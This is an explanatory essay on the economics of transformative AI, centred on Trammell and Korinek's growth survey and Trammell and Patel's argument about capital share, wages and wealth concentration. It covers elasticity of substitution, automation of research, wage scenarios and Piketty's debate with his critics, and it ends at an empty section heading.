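# Philip Trammell on transformative AI, the capital share and inequality

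## How replacing labor with capital changes growth and income shares

Philip Trammell is an economist who studies what would happen to growth, wages and ownership if machines could do all work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, called him its head of economics in June and July 2026 and now lists him as a senior researcher. He is also a research scholar at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab.

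Trammell argues that once machines can replace workers, more of each year's income goes to the people who own machines. If few people own them, income concentrates, and a government that objects has to consider taxing capital. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out the claims about concentration and taxation in a December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The claim about income shares draws on a survey of growth theory that Trammell wrote with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia.

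The survey's conclusions became firmer from one version to the next. Trammell and Korinek (2020) subtitled *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* a guide to "the vast range of possibilities", and the outcomes they listed for growth ran from a slowdown to infinite output in finite time. In the version that the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated in October 2023, they wrote that letting capital replicate itself "typically speeds up growth and lowers the labor share". In their September 2025 rewrite, they changed "typically" to "robustly", and they now hold that automating production would have both effects under almost any standard assumptions. They moved the other way on automating research, which they now think may not transform the economy by itself. In the survey, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, they still work out what follows if AI reaches a certain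 level and put no probability on its getting there.

### Steady growth, steady shares and the elasticity of substitution

In this literature, capital means everything productive other than human labor, such as buildings, machines, chips and robots. The capital share is the fraction of total income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labor share is the rest, which goes to workers as wages. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. The labor share equals the wage times the number of workers, divided by output, and in rich countries it has long been around 60% or somewhat more.

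In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that in Britain and the United States, output per person grew at a roughly constant rate over long periods and the labor share stayed roughly constant. Other industrial countries fit the same pattern, and most growth theory since then has started from these "Kaldor facts". There is some dispute about whether the labor share is still constant. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, noted that some economists see a fall over the last 20 to 30 years, while others find none when the accounting rules are held constant. Constant growth describes only the industrial era. World growth sped up sharply with the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Korinek see no reason to rule out its doing so again.

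Whether AI would break the two regularities depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labor in production. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor and firms respond by using 2% more capital per worker, the elasticity is two. Conversely, when capital per worker rises by 1%, the rental price of capital relative to the wage has to fall by 1% divided by the elasticity before firms will use all the capital. Capital owners then rent out more units at a lower price each, and their share of income rises or falls depending on which change is larger.

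Take an economy with a capital share of one third and multiply capital per worker by ten, leaving technology alone.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pay per unit of capital, relative to the wage | Capital share | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls to 1/100 | 5% | up 43% |
| 1 | falls to 1/10 | 33% | up 115% |
| 2 | falls to about 1/3 | 61% | up 196% |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one, economists call them gross complements, and more capital lowers the capital share. When it is above one, they are gross substitutes, and more capital raises the share. Consumer goods behave in the same way. Little can replace food, so people spent a smaller part of their incomes on it as it became plentiful. Factory goods easily replaced handmade goods, so people spent a larger part of their incomes on factory goods as these became plentiful.

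The last column shows that at an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite amount of capital would raise output per worker by only 50%, because there would be too few people to run the machines. Most estimates put today's economy at an elasticity of one or below, so accumulating machines alone cannot explain two centuries of growth. The explanation has to be labor-augmenting technology, meaning advances that have the same effect as adding workers. If such advances make the workforce 2% more effective each year, and people save a steady fraction of their income, capital also grows by 2% a year. The ratio of capital to effective labor then stays constant, and so do the income shares.

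Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones offer an explanation for why so much automation has left labor's share unchanged, in a model that the survey adopts. In the model, output requires many tasks, none of which can easily make up for a shortage of another, and machines can do only some of them. When automation halves the number of tasks that only people can do, twice as many people work on each remaining task. With plenty of capital to do the other tasks, this has the same effect as making workers more productive. If automation removes a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows steadily and labor keeps its share. This pattern ends when no human tasks are left, but it can end earlier if automation outpaces investment so much that there are too few machines for the tasks they could do.

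### When machines can do everything that workers do

Trammell and Korinek's simplest case is the extreme one, in which a machine can replace a worker at any task:

Y = AK + BL

Y is output, K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers, A is how much a unit of capital produces in a year, and B is how much a worker produces in a year. Since output can take the form of new machines, A also measures how many machines one machine can build in a year. In this equation, capital can produce output without labor. It can therefore sustain growth by producing more capital, even with no new workers and no new technology. This is called capital-driven growth.

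Suppose capital and labor each earn 100 at the start, and A is 0.5, so the capital stock is 200. Owners save 30% of their capital income, which adds 15% to the stock each year, and 5% of the stock wears out, so capital grows by 10% a year. After ten years labor still earns 100, but capital earns 259, and labor's share has dropped from 50% to 28%. After 25 years it is about 8%. After 50 years capital earns more than 11,700 and labor's share is under 1%, although wages have not fallen. Total output, which grew by 5% in the first year, is by then growing by almost 10% a year.

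These numbers depend on machines being cheap to reproduce. At the same rates of saving and depreciation, capital does not grow unless a machine produces at least a sixth of its cost each year. With A at 0.5, it produces half. Trammell and Korinek note more generally that the result fails if people save almost nothing or if capital can be reproduced only very slowly.

If A rises, much of that doubt goes away and growth accelerates. Suppose A starts at 0.5 and grows by 2% a year. After 35 years it reaches 1, and capital grows by 25% a year (30% of 1, less 5% for wear). After another 35 years A is 2 and capital grows by 55% a year. Developers also gain a reason to raise A once labor no longer limits output. Until then, they earn most from technology that makes workers more effective. After that, the better investment is capital-augmenting technology, which acts like having more machines and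 so raises A in this equation.

Models disagree about whether people would respond by saving less. Some suggest they would, for instance those in which retirees who want to spend soon hold most of the capital. Others suggest they would save more, because people who live on capital income now save a larger share of their income than wage earners do. Trammell and Korinek argue that, under the usual assumptions about how people trade the present against the future, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. The return on saving equals A, so as A keeps rising, an owner gives up more and more future consumption for each unit consumed today. Saving could fall fast enough only if owners lost nearly all interest in additional future consumption as they grew richer.

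Perfect replacement of labor by capital is a simplifying assumption. With any elasticity of substitution that stays above one, growth and the labor share each move in the same direction as they would under perfect replacement, though wages behave differently. The one narrow exception is an economy where machines can build machines without human help, but consumer goods are produced with an elasticity of exactly one. Consumption then grows fast and labor keeps a constant share. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires that exact value.

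### Why rising wages lead to automation

The arrival of the machines has so far been an assumption. The 2025 rewrite adds an argument, going back to work by Robin Hanson and others, that they would arrive eventually even if engineers never improved them.

Capital in this model can take two forms: equipment that helps workers, and robots that replace them. A robot that does one worker's job has a fixed cost. At first nobody builds any, because labor is cheap and equipment pays better. Ordinary growth then raises the amount of equipment per worker, and the wage with it, while the return on equipment stays flat. Sooner or later a robot earns more than another piece of equipment. The crossing point comes when

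K/L > (cost of a robot) × α/(1 − α),

where α is equipment's share of income. At a share of one third, the right-hand side is half the cost of a robot. Say that the robot costs $1 million and that the economy has $250,000 of equipment per worker, growing by 2% a year. Firms start to build robots 35 years later, when equipment per worker passes $500,000. From then on owners split new capital between equipment and robots, and total output becomes a weighted sum of K and L, which is the equation of the simplest case again.

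In Hanson's own version, from 2001, output growth jumps from 4.3% a year before robots pay for themselves to 45% a year afterward, though he assumed that the cost of effective capital halves every two years.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that fast growth and a collapsing labor share will probably come eventually, whether or not there are signs of them in today's data, and that governments will find it hard to steer technology away from this outcome permanently. The argument depends on the cost of robots not rising with wages, as it would if people still had to build them. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray studied this possibility, and Trammell and Korinek reviewed a simplified version of their model in 2023. If robots can do every other job but not enough of the work of making robots, output rises to a higher level and then stops growing. Labor's share approaches 100%, because human work is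 the scarce input behind everything else. Growth continues without human work only if robots employed in making robots can more than replace themselves.

Trammell told Patel that, in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated. A factory may run almost without staff, but people made its machines and their parts. Counting labor along the whole supply chain, he puts the capital share of American computers and electronics at about 50% and describes it as very stable.

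### Automating research

AI might automate research before it automates production. This could speed up growth more, since research improves the machines themselves, but Trammell and Korinek are less sure of the effect because ideas get harder to find.

The standard model, which Charles Jones published in 1995, makes the growth rate of technology proportional to

R^λ / T^β

where T is the level of technology and R is research effort. The exponent β says how much harder each advance becomes as technology progresses. The exponent λ says how well research scales when more people do it at once, and it falls below one if they duplicate each other's work. What matters is the ratio λ/β, the return to research: one doubling of research effort eventually brings λ/β doublings of technology. With a constant number of researchers, growth fades. It has held steady only because the number of researchers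 kept rising.

If capital can do research, better technology raises output, higher output funds more machines, and those machines do more research. For this loop to accelerate while production still needs workers, the return to research has to exceed one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the intuition. Each doubling of research effort yields more than enough to double it again if the return is above one, but too little if the return is below one, in which case progress slows.

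Estimates fall on both sides of that line:

- For the whole economy, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put the return at about 1/3, so that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by 26%. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu raise this to about 3/5. They argue that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession expanded, a problem that copies of a single excellent AI model would not have.
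- For semiconductors it is about 5, because the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency. That figure credits the industry's own researchers with all of the progress and none of it to advances made elsewhere.
- For AI software it is probably above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), found that software has likely improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

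At the economy-wide figure of 1/3, automating research with a constant population produces a burst of progress that fades. With a growing population, it raises long-run technology growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate. The burst could still be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. A burst of this size might be enough to yield the machines that automate production.

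The software estimate matters most for AI, and it is uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Trammell, collect existing measurements in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Estimates of how fast frontier algorithms become more efficient range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, while staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips more than threefold. If research effort as a whole tripled each year, the return would be between 0.8 and 2.1. Even a return above one is not enough unless better AI translates fully into more research. They roughly calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual productivity gain per point has been around 9% since the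 launch of coding agents and is rising.

There may also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to find, build and test the improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others. Standard models omit this limit, so progress can be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly the methods for dividing and recombining research improve. If they keep up with the number of virtual researchers, the standard result holds. If they lag somewhat, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If they lag badly, growth settles at a higher rate and stops accelerating.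 Hardly anyone has measured this, as Trammell acknowledges, so past rates of progress in AI software cannot establish whether or when growth will explode.

If only research were automated, labor would probably keep a positive share of income, however fast technology advanced, because firms would still need workers to produce goods. The labor share collapses when capital replaces labor in production.

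If both research and production are automated, growth can explode with a much lower return to research. Suppose output is proportional to T × K^α, where α is capital's share in production. A technological advance now raises output directly and again through the extra capital that the higher output funds, so the return to research has to exceed only 1 − α. At a capital share of one third, that threshold is two thirds. As machines take over production and α approaches one, the threshold approaches zero. Any positive return is then enough, so growth explodes whether the return is 1/3 or 5. Even if technology is held to a constant rate of improvement, the growth rate of output still rises exponentially, as it did when A improved by 2% a year.

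If software research is fully automated, growth may become explosive even with little automation in the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector also helps other sectors and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research, together with 5% automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years. This is compatible with the 9% figure, which describes AI that assists researchers, whereas the simulation starts from AI that has replaced them in software. A singularity here means that output in the equations becomes infinite at a definite date. Physics rules that out, and even in 2020 Trammell and Korinek did not take it literally. They treat such a curve as a description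 of the economy only until land, energy or some other input runs short.

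## What happens to wages, and whether labor's share would fall to zero

If automation multiplies output and shrinks labor's share, wages rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is two, and the number of workers and their technology stay fixed, wages are proportional to the square root of output. When output grows a hundredfold, wages grow tenfold and labor's share falls to a tenth of its earlier level. At other elasticities, wages are proportional to output raised to the power of one divided by the elasticity.

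| Elasticity of substitution | Wages after output grows a hundredfold | Labor share, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22 times as high | 13% |
| 2 | 10 times as high | 6% |
| 5 | 2.5 times as high | 1.5% |
| Perfect replacement | unchanged | 0.6% |

Trammell and Korinek compare the robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once investors have built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If the skills differ, the two groups gain by specializing. Workers whose jobs the newcomers do especially well may earn less, but the original workers' total pay goes up. Mookherjee and Ray (2021) reach a similar result in a model where machines displace workers gradually. Real wages in that model can keep rising indefinitely, even without technical progress.

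### How wages could fall

David Ricardo at first expected the machines of the Industrial Revolution to benefit everyone, but he later changed his mind. Krugman explains in modern terms that Ricardo had realized technology can raise GDP and still lower wages if it shifts demand strongly enough from labor to capital. Trammell and Korinek describe two ways this could happen under full automation.

Wages could fall if owners move capital from workers' equipment into robots. Suppose that some firms produce with robots alone and others with workers and equipment. When robots become more productive, owners shift capital into them until the remaining equipment earns as much as the robots do. Each worker then has less equipment and produces less. If equipment earns a third of income in the firms that employ people, a fourfold rise in robot productivity cuts equipment per worker to an eighth of its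 previous level and halves the wage. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress labor-depleting. Wages still rise if the technology that workers use improves fast enough, in this example more than half as fast as the robots.

Wages could also fall if something in fixed supply, such as land, becomes scarce. As machines multiply, there is less land for each machine and each worker. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, and Trammell and Korinek work out what happens if land's share stays at 5%. Before automation, with a capital share of 33%, output grows about 1.5 times as fast as technology improves, because extra output allows more investment in capital. After automation, the capital share is 95% and output grows 20 times as fast as technology. If technology improves by 1% a year, output growth rises from 1.5% to 20% a year. The fixed supply of land keeps growth from accelerating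 without limit, but labor's share still falls to zero.

With a land share this small, wages fall only if machines can replace people almost perfectly. When all progress is capital-augmenting, the elasticity of substitution between the two must exceed 20. At an elasticity of two, a hundredfold rise in output still raises wages about ninefold, compared with tenfold without the land constraint. If land's share were 20%, wages would fall at any elasticity above five.

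If nothing could make up for a lack of land, growth would stop and landowners would end up with nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because resources' share of income is not noticeably rising and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives both an upper and a lower limit on wages. In his model, AI can do any job if it has enough computing power. No employer will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that would do the same job, so wages level off while output keeps growing with the stock of computers, and labor's share goes to zero. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. To match eight billion brains, computing capacity would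 still have to grow by a factor of 100,000 to 10 million, which would take one to two decades if it keeps doubling every ten months.

The lower limit comes from a thought experiment. A group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Because they always have this option, workers' total wages cannot end up below the old level. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to bid for them against whoever runs the machines. Equipment is one such resource. Workers in Restrepo's original economy use no capital, so his result does not rule out wage losses from labor-depleting technology. The result also applies only to total wages. The wage of people with a particular skill can drop suddenly when AI takes over the last task that skill was good for.

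Economists cannot say from today's data which of these cases applies. Korinek and Donghyun Suh calibrated a model in which wages first rise and then fall to a low level as the last tasks are automated. In the 2025 rewrite of the survey, Trammell and Korinek caution that the final wage level depends on the form of the equation. Two versions that fit the present economy equally well can give quite different wages after full automation.

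### Would capital keep growing?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but he argues that a labor share of zero is a knife-edge case, requiring either perfect replacement of labor or capital that grows without end. People add capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. Albrecht thinks that advanced AI hardware could lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer models outclass it. With another 3% as the reward for waiting, a new machine would have to return 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps at a capital share of 70% or 80%. Albrecht reports that Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, came to much the same conclusion.

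Even if capital can perfectly replace labor, labor's share falls to zero only if capital keeps growing, because a worker still earns B in the equation Y = AK + BL. Albrecht's case therefore depends on whether capital would stop accumulating.

As Albrecht acknowledges, the return on capital falls toward a floor but never below it, as long as the elasticity of substitution stays above one and no other input runs short. Any floor above 33% keeps the return above the hurdle forever, so a wide range of values is enough. The floor can also rise as developers make capital more productive. If it starts at 20% and grows by 2% a year, it passes 33% after about 25 years.

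Albrecht also mentions land as a source of diminishing returns. In the survey's version of that case, land stops capital accumulation only if technology stops improving. With steady technological progress, capital keeps growing and labor's share keeps falling.

When machines become obsolete because new ones are cheaper, the owners of the old machines lose money, but accumulation may not stop. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and earns $20,000 a year, a return of 20%. Wear takes 5% a year, the price of new machines falls by 25% a year, and savers want 3%, so the required return is 33%, Albrecht's figure. After two years, a new machine of the same kind costs about $56,000. If it still earns $20,000 a year, the return is 36% and investment is worthwhile. The falling price adds a fixed amount to the required return, but it keeps raising the return on each new dollar invested.

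This works only if the machine's earnings hold up. If they also fall by 25% a year, the return stays at 20% and never reaches the hurdle. That could happen because new machines compete with old ones for scarce electricity, or because people care less and less about what machines produce. But Patel pointed out in June 2026 that Nvidia's H100, a prominent chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Demand for computing was growing unusually fast in those years, so this is weak evidence about the long run.

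Albrecht's argument about the transition is stronger. Labor's share could stay at 50% or 30% for decades before falling further, and workers would still have substantial incomes during that time.

### If people tire of automated goods

Alex Imas suggests that labor's share might stay high even if machines could make everything, because people value human involvement in some services. He calls these services the relational sector. They include the work of dancers and musicians, but also parts of other jobs. For example, AI might take over a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, but patients might still pay extra for a person to deliver the news and support them. If people tire of automated goods as these become plentiful, they will spend a growing share of their income on such services.

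Trammell shows how strong this effect could be in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought. In his example, machine-made goods can give a person at most ten units of wellbeing, and human services can give at most one. Each additional good or service adds less wellbeing than the one before. People with one machine-made good and one human service spend 9% of their budget on human services. If they have five machine-made goods and still one human service, the share rises to 52%, and with ten goods it is 99%. By then another machine-made good would add almost no wellbeing, while another human service would add as much as it would have at the start.

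In standard growth models, economists usually assume that one unit of output can become either a new machine or a consumer good, at a price that never changes. Under that assumption, labor keeps a high share only if it also limits the production of machines. Trammell and Korinek's firm conclusion that the labor share would collapse depends partly on this simplification. If machines can build machines but cannot provide what consumers most want, the price of machines can fall faster than their number grows.

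Imas has some experimental evidence that people value human involvement for its own sake. He and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay for an art print, using a method in which participants spent real money. Some were told that a person had made the print, and others that an AI had. When only one copy existed, people valued the human print much more highly. When there were 500 copies, the human print's value dropped a lot, while the AI print's value did not change. Imas's explanation is that a unique print connects the buyer with the artist, and mass production breaks that connection. He did not give the size of these effects, which is what matters for labor's share. The experiment also covers only one kind of good, and Imas says economists lack the data to tell how many jobs are like this.

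Some historical evidence supports Imas. Machines took over most of the jobs that existed in Ricardo's time, and people spent the savings on services that employed other people. Computing also lost value as it became plentiful. Its share of the economy has fallen, according to work by Charles Jones, although the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. Trammell describes Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, as a halving of the value of computation every 18 months.

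Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall, mainly because new kinds of automated goods keep appearing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Spending on singers is still negligible today because people invented cars, smartphones and much else that no number of horses could replace. Coca-Cola's original drink is a smaller example. Its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% because competitors kept introducing new drinks, even though the company could limit supply as it liked. Advanced AI could speed up the arrival of new automated goods by inventing new uses for itself.

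Trammell cites a 2023 study by Joachim Hubmer of the recent American economy, where both of the forces that favor labor were present. Capital goods became cheaper relative to consumer goods, and richer people spent more of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labor to produce. Labor's share fell anyway, because technology made capital useful in more ways. But people were still necessary to produce almost everything during that period, so the study cannot show how much consumers would pay for human involvement alone.

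Human services would also compete with automated ones for people's time. A concert takes an evening, and if automated entertainment became good enough, many people would not attend a human performance even for free. Restrepo similarly doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor just because it lacked a human touch.

Some savers may never tire of capital. They might want to explore space, gain political influence, or create as many happy minds as possible. Trammell argues that such people would save more than others and eventually own most of the wealth, so the economy would increasingly produce what they want. In principle, a single person could bring the capital share to 100%. Imas replied that rich people eventually die, and that they have usually wanted admiration and spent their fortunes on things like libraries, but he conceded that a few exceptions might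 be enough if wealth became very concentrated. Trammell thinks such exceptions have always existed, but that heirs and foundations spent the money before it could dominate the economy.

The disagreement is about whether inventors create new automated goods faster than people tire of old ones, and nobody has measured that for goods that do not exist yet. Trammell calls a falling labor share his central prediction but says it "could go either way". His wider argument does not depend on labor's share reaching exactly zero. He notes that the consequences for inequality would be much the same if the share settled below 5%, or if it stayed higher only because a few star performers earned enormous sums.

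### Scenarios for 2030 and the evidence so far

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate how far labor's share might move by 2030 in three scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities. They start from a labor share of 60% and assume that AI takes over a growing part of cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs.

| Compared with an economy without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
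|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises but unemployment reaches 11.9%, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all the increase in GDP goes to owners of capital. The result depends on how easily the economy can add capital. The average wage in this scenario is 9% lower than without AI if capital is hard to expand, and 30% higher if investors can add as much as they like at the current return. Investment therefore protects wages in the short run, although it eventually shrinks labor's share.

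These scenarios cannot settle the argument about the long run, because Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics and assume that tasks cannot easily substitute for one another, so people remain necessary throughout. Labor's share falls in their model because AI takes over tasks. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical expectations about AI imply a labor share of about 57% in 2030.

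A drop from 60% to 56% would nearly match the whole decline in the American labor share over the four decades after 1980. That decline is itself disputed, because it depends on accounting choices. Statisticians must decide how much of a self-employed person's income is wages and how much is profit. They count stock given to employees as pay only when the tax authorities treat it as ordinary income, which leaves out some of the stock options common in technology firms. Researchers at Epoch AI, including Trammell, estimated in August 2026 that official statistics miss most of the income the AI chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States, and so understate GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. If most of the missing income is profit, the official labor share is slightly too high.

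Trammell looks for a different sign of change, a good whose entire supply chain runs without people. Suppose a nearly empty factory pays $10 of every $100 in sales as wages, keeps $20 as profit and spends $70 on parts. If the makers of the parts pay out 60% of their revenue as wages, labor still receives $52 of the $100. Counted this way, capital's share is still only about 50% for American computers and electronics, but Trammell expects it to reach 100% for at least some goods eventually. Even then, the capital share of the whole economy might not rise, because people could tire of those goods faster than their quantity grew.

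## How ownership could concentrate after full automation

Once most income goes to capital, inequality depends on who owns the capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel base their account of who would own it on the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty argued that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributed to better money managers and a wider choice of investments.

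Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Faster saving by the rich makes incomes more unequal only if capital's share of income stays large as capital accumulates. Two companies produce 60–80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good or a close substitute for it. Nearly all income would then go to capital.

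### Piketty and the evidence on the past

In Piketty's model, the value of capital relative to yearly output settles at the saving rate divided by the growth rate. In an example from Raval's *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?* (2019), people save 12% of income and growth slows from 3% to 1% a year, so capital rises from 4 times yearly output to 12 times. The effect on income shares depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. With an elasticity of 1.5, this tripling would raise capital's share of income from 30% to 43%, while with an elasticity of 0.5, it would cut the share from 30% to 10%.

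Piketty put the elasticity at 1.3 to 1.6. He based this on France, Germany, Britain and the United States, where capital's value relative to output and its share of income both fell between 1910 and 1950 and both rose between 1980 and 2010.

Critics replied that Piketty measured capital at market prices, which can change even when the amount of capital doesn't. *Piketty's Elasticity of Substitution* (Semieniuk 2016) shows how this happens with land. If the return investors demand falls from 6% to 5%, a plot with an unchanged rent becomes 20% more expensive, and measured capital rises although nobody has produced any new capital. *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (Rognlie 2014) found that housing accounted for nearly all of the long-term rise in capital relative to income, and for more than all of the rise in capital's share of income. Without housing, the amount of capital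 rose slightly relative to income and its share fell slightly, as one would expect with an elasticity below one.

Rognlie also pointed out that Piketty counted income after depreciation, while most estimates of the elasticity use income before depreciation. If capital earns 10% a year and loses 5% to wear, and more capital pushes the gross return down to 9%, the net return falls from 5% to 4%, a drop of a fifth. Accumulation is therefore worse for net capital income than for gross capital income. Raval calculates that Piketty's range becomes 1.7 to 2.1 when converted to the usual gross measure. Raval also collected 44 other estimates, with a median of 0.54. Trammell and Patel cite a larger review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The finding that capital does not easily replace labor is very robust, at least for the United States.

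These estimates all depend on assumptions about technology. Raval notes that any elasticity can fit the historical record if technology took a suitable path. In data on American manufacturing from 1970 to 2010, he gets an elasticity of 1.9 if he assumes technology favored neither capital nor labor, and 0.56 if he lets it save labor at a steady rate. The second estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 0.05 to 1.07.

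Trammell and Patel have two further arguments that don't rely on such estimates. First, inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which suggests that labor was the scarce input. If a company had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. Second, growth in the richest economies has been roughly steady for centuries. It would have accelerated if capital could have replaced labor all along.

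Piketty defended a narrower position than the one his critics attacked. In *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2015), he prefers to explain the recent rise in capital's share by changes in prices and bargaining power, especially in sectors such as real estate and energy. He writes that easy replacement of labor is not his "favored interpretation" of the evidence, though he adds that robots may matter in the future. He also attributes most of the rise in top American incomes between 1980 and 2010 to unequal pay, which his theory of wealth does not explain.

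Trammell and Patel overstate Piketty's position when they attribute to him the view that capital has easily replaced labor for hundreds of years. Piketty and Gabriel Zucman thought that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was possibly well below one in the 18th and 19th centuries and rose above one later. The evidence still counts against an elasticity above one in recent decades. The dispute matters for the argument about the future mainly because, if accumulation by the rich has so far pushed returns down and wages up, full automation would remove that check on inequality.

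### When incomes become as unequal as wealth

Even if no fortune grew faster than any other, a rising capital share would make incomes much more unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and most of them live on wages.

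If everyone held the same mix of assets, each person's income would be proportional to their wealth once the capital share reached one. The Gini coefficient for income would then rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

People hold different mixes of assets, however, and the poor own those that would gain least. The poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy, and Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich would bid for it. Land might become valuable if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but little of a typical house's price is for the land itself. Buyers pay mostly for the building and for being close to other people. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in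 Montana.

Companies would gain more, and their ownership is much more concentrated. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of public stocks, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. Even if ownership were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.9, so the true figure is probably higher. Ownership of startups is even more concentrated.

Trammell and Patel expect stocks as a whole to pay more, but they don't predict which industries will do best. That is harder to know, since a new technology may mostly benefit its users. Railroads made their engineers and owners little money compared with how much they helped people who could now ship goods cheaply.

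### Why some fortunes would outgrow others

Inequality would stop growing at this point if all owners paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and had no unexpected gains or losses. Every fortune would then grow at the same pace, and the Gini coefficient for income would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 as an illustration.

Owners are unlikely to meet all these conditions. Suppose two people have equal fortunes and no wages, but one saves 80% of her income and the other saves 50% of his. At a return of 10%, her fortune grows by 8% a year and his by 5%. After a century, her fortune is about 17 times as large as his. The gap widens faster when returns are higher, as they might be in an economy where machines build machines.

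| Return on capital | Growth of the two fortunes | Ratio after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% and 2.5% a year | 4 to 1 |
| 10% | 8% and 5% a year | 17 to 1 |
| 30% | 24% and 15% a year | about 1,900 to 1 |

Differences in returns have the same effect. If both people save 80%, but one earns 12% and the other 10%, the first has more than four times as much after a century.

A rich family could also fall behind by spending more of its income than other owners do. In Piketty's example, the economy grows by 1% a year and capital earns 5%, so a family can spend 80% of its capital income and still keep its share of the country's wealth. That is no longer possible when growth comes from reinvested capital income. If capital earns 10% and owners on average reinvest 80% of their income, the economy grows by 8%, and a family must also reinvest 80% to keep its share.

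Piketty expects wealth inequality to level off eventually, because families keep moving up and down. Some have many children, some make bad investments, and some spend everything. In his model, these shocks hold inequality at a finite level that is very sensitive to the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate. In a simple simulation, widening the gap from two to three percentage points raises the top 1%'s share of wealth from 20–30% to 50–60%, its level in Europe before the First World War.

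Trammell and Patel think AI might make such shocks rare. It could help make the world more stable, and people might live much longer or control more tightly what their heirs do. The claim that inequality would grow without limit depends on such shocks becoming rare, which is more a guess about institutions than a result in economics.

### Who can buy the fastest-growing companies

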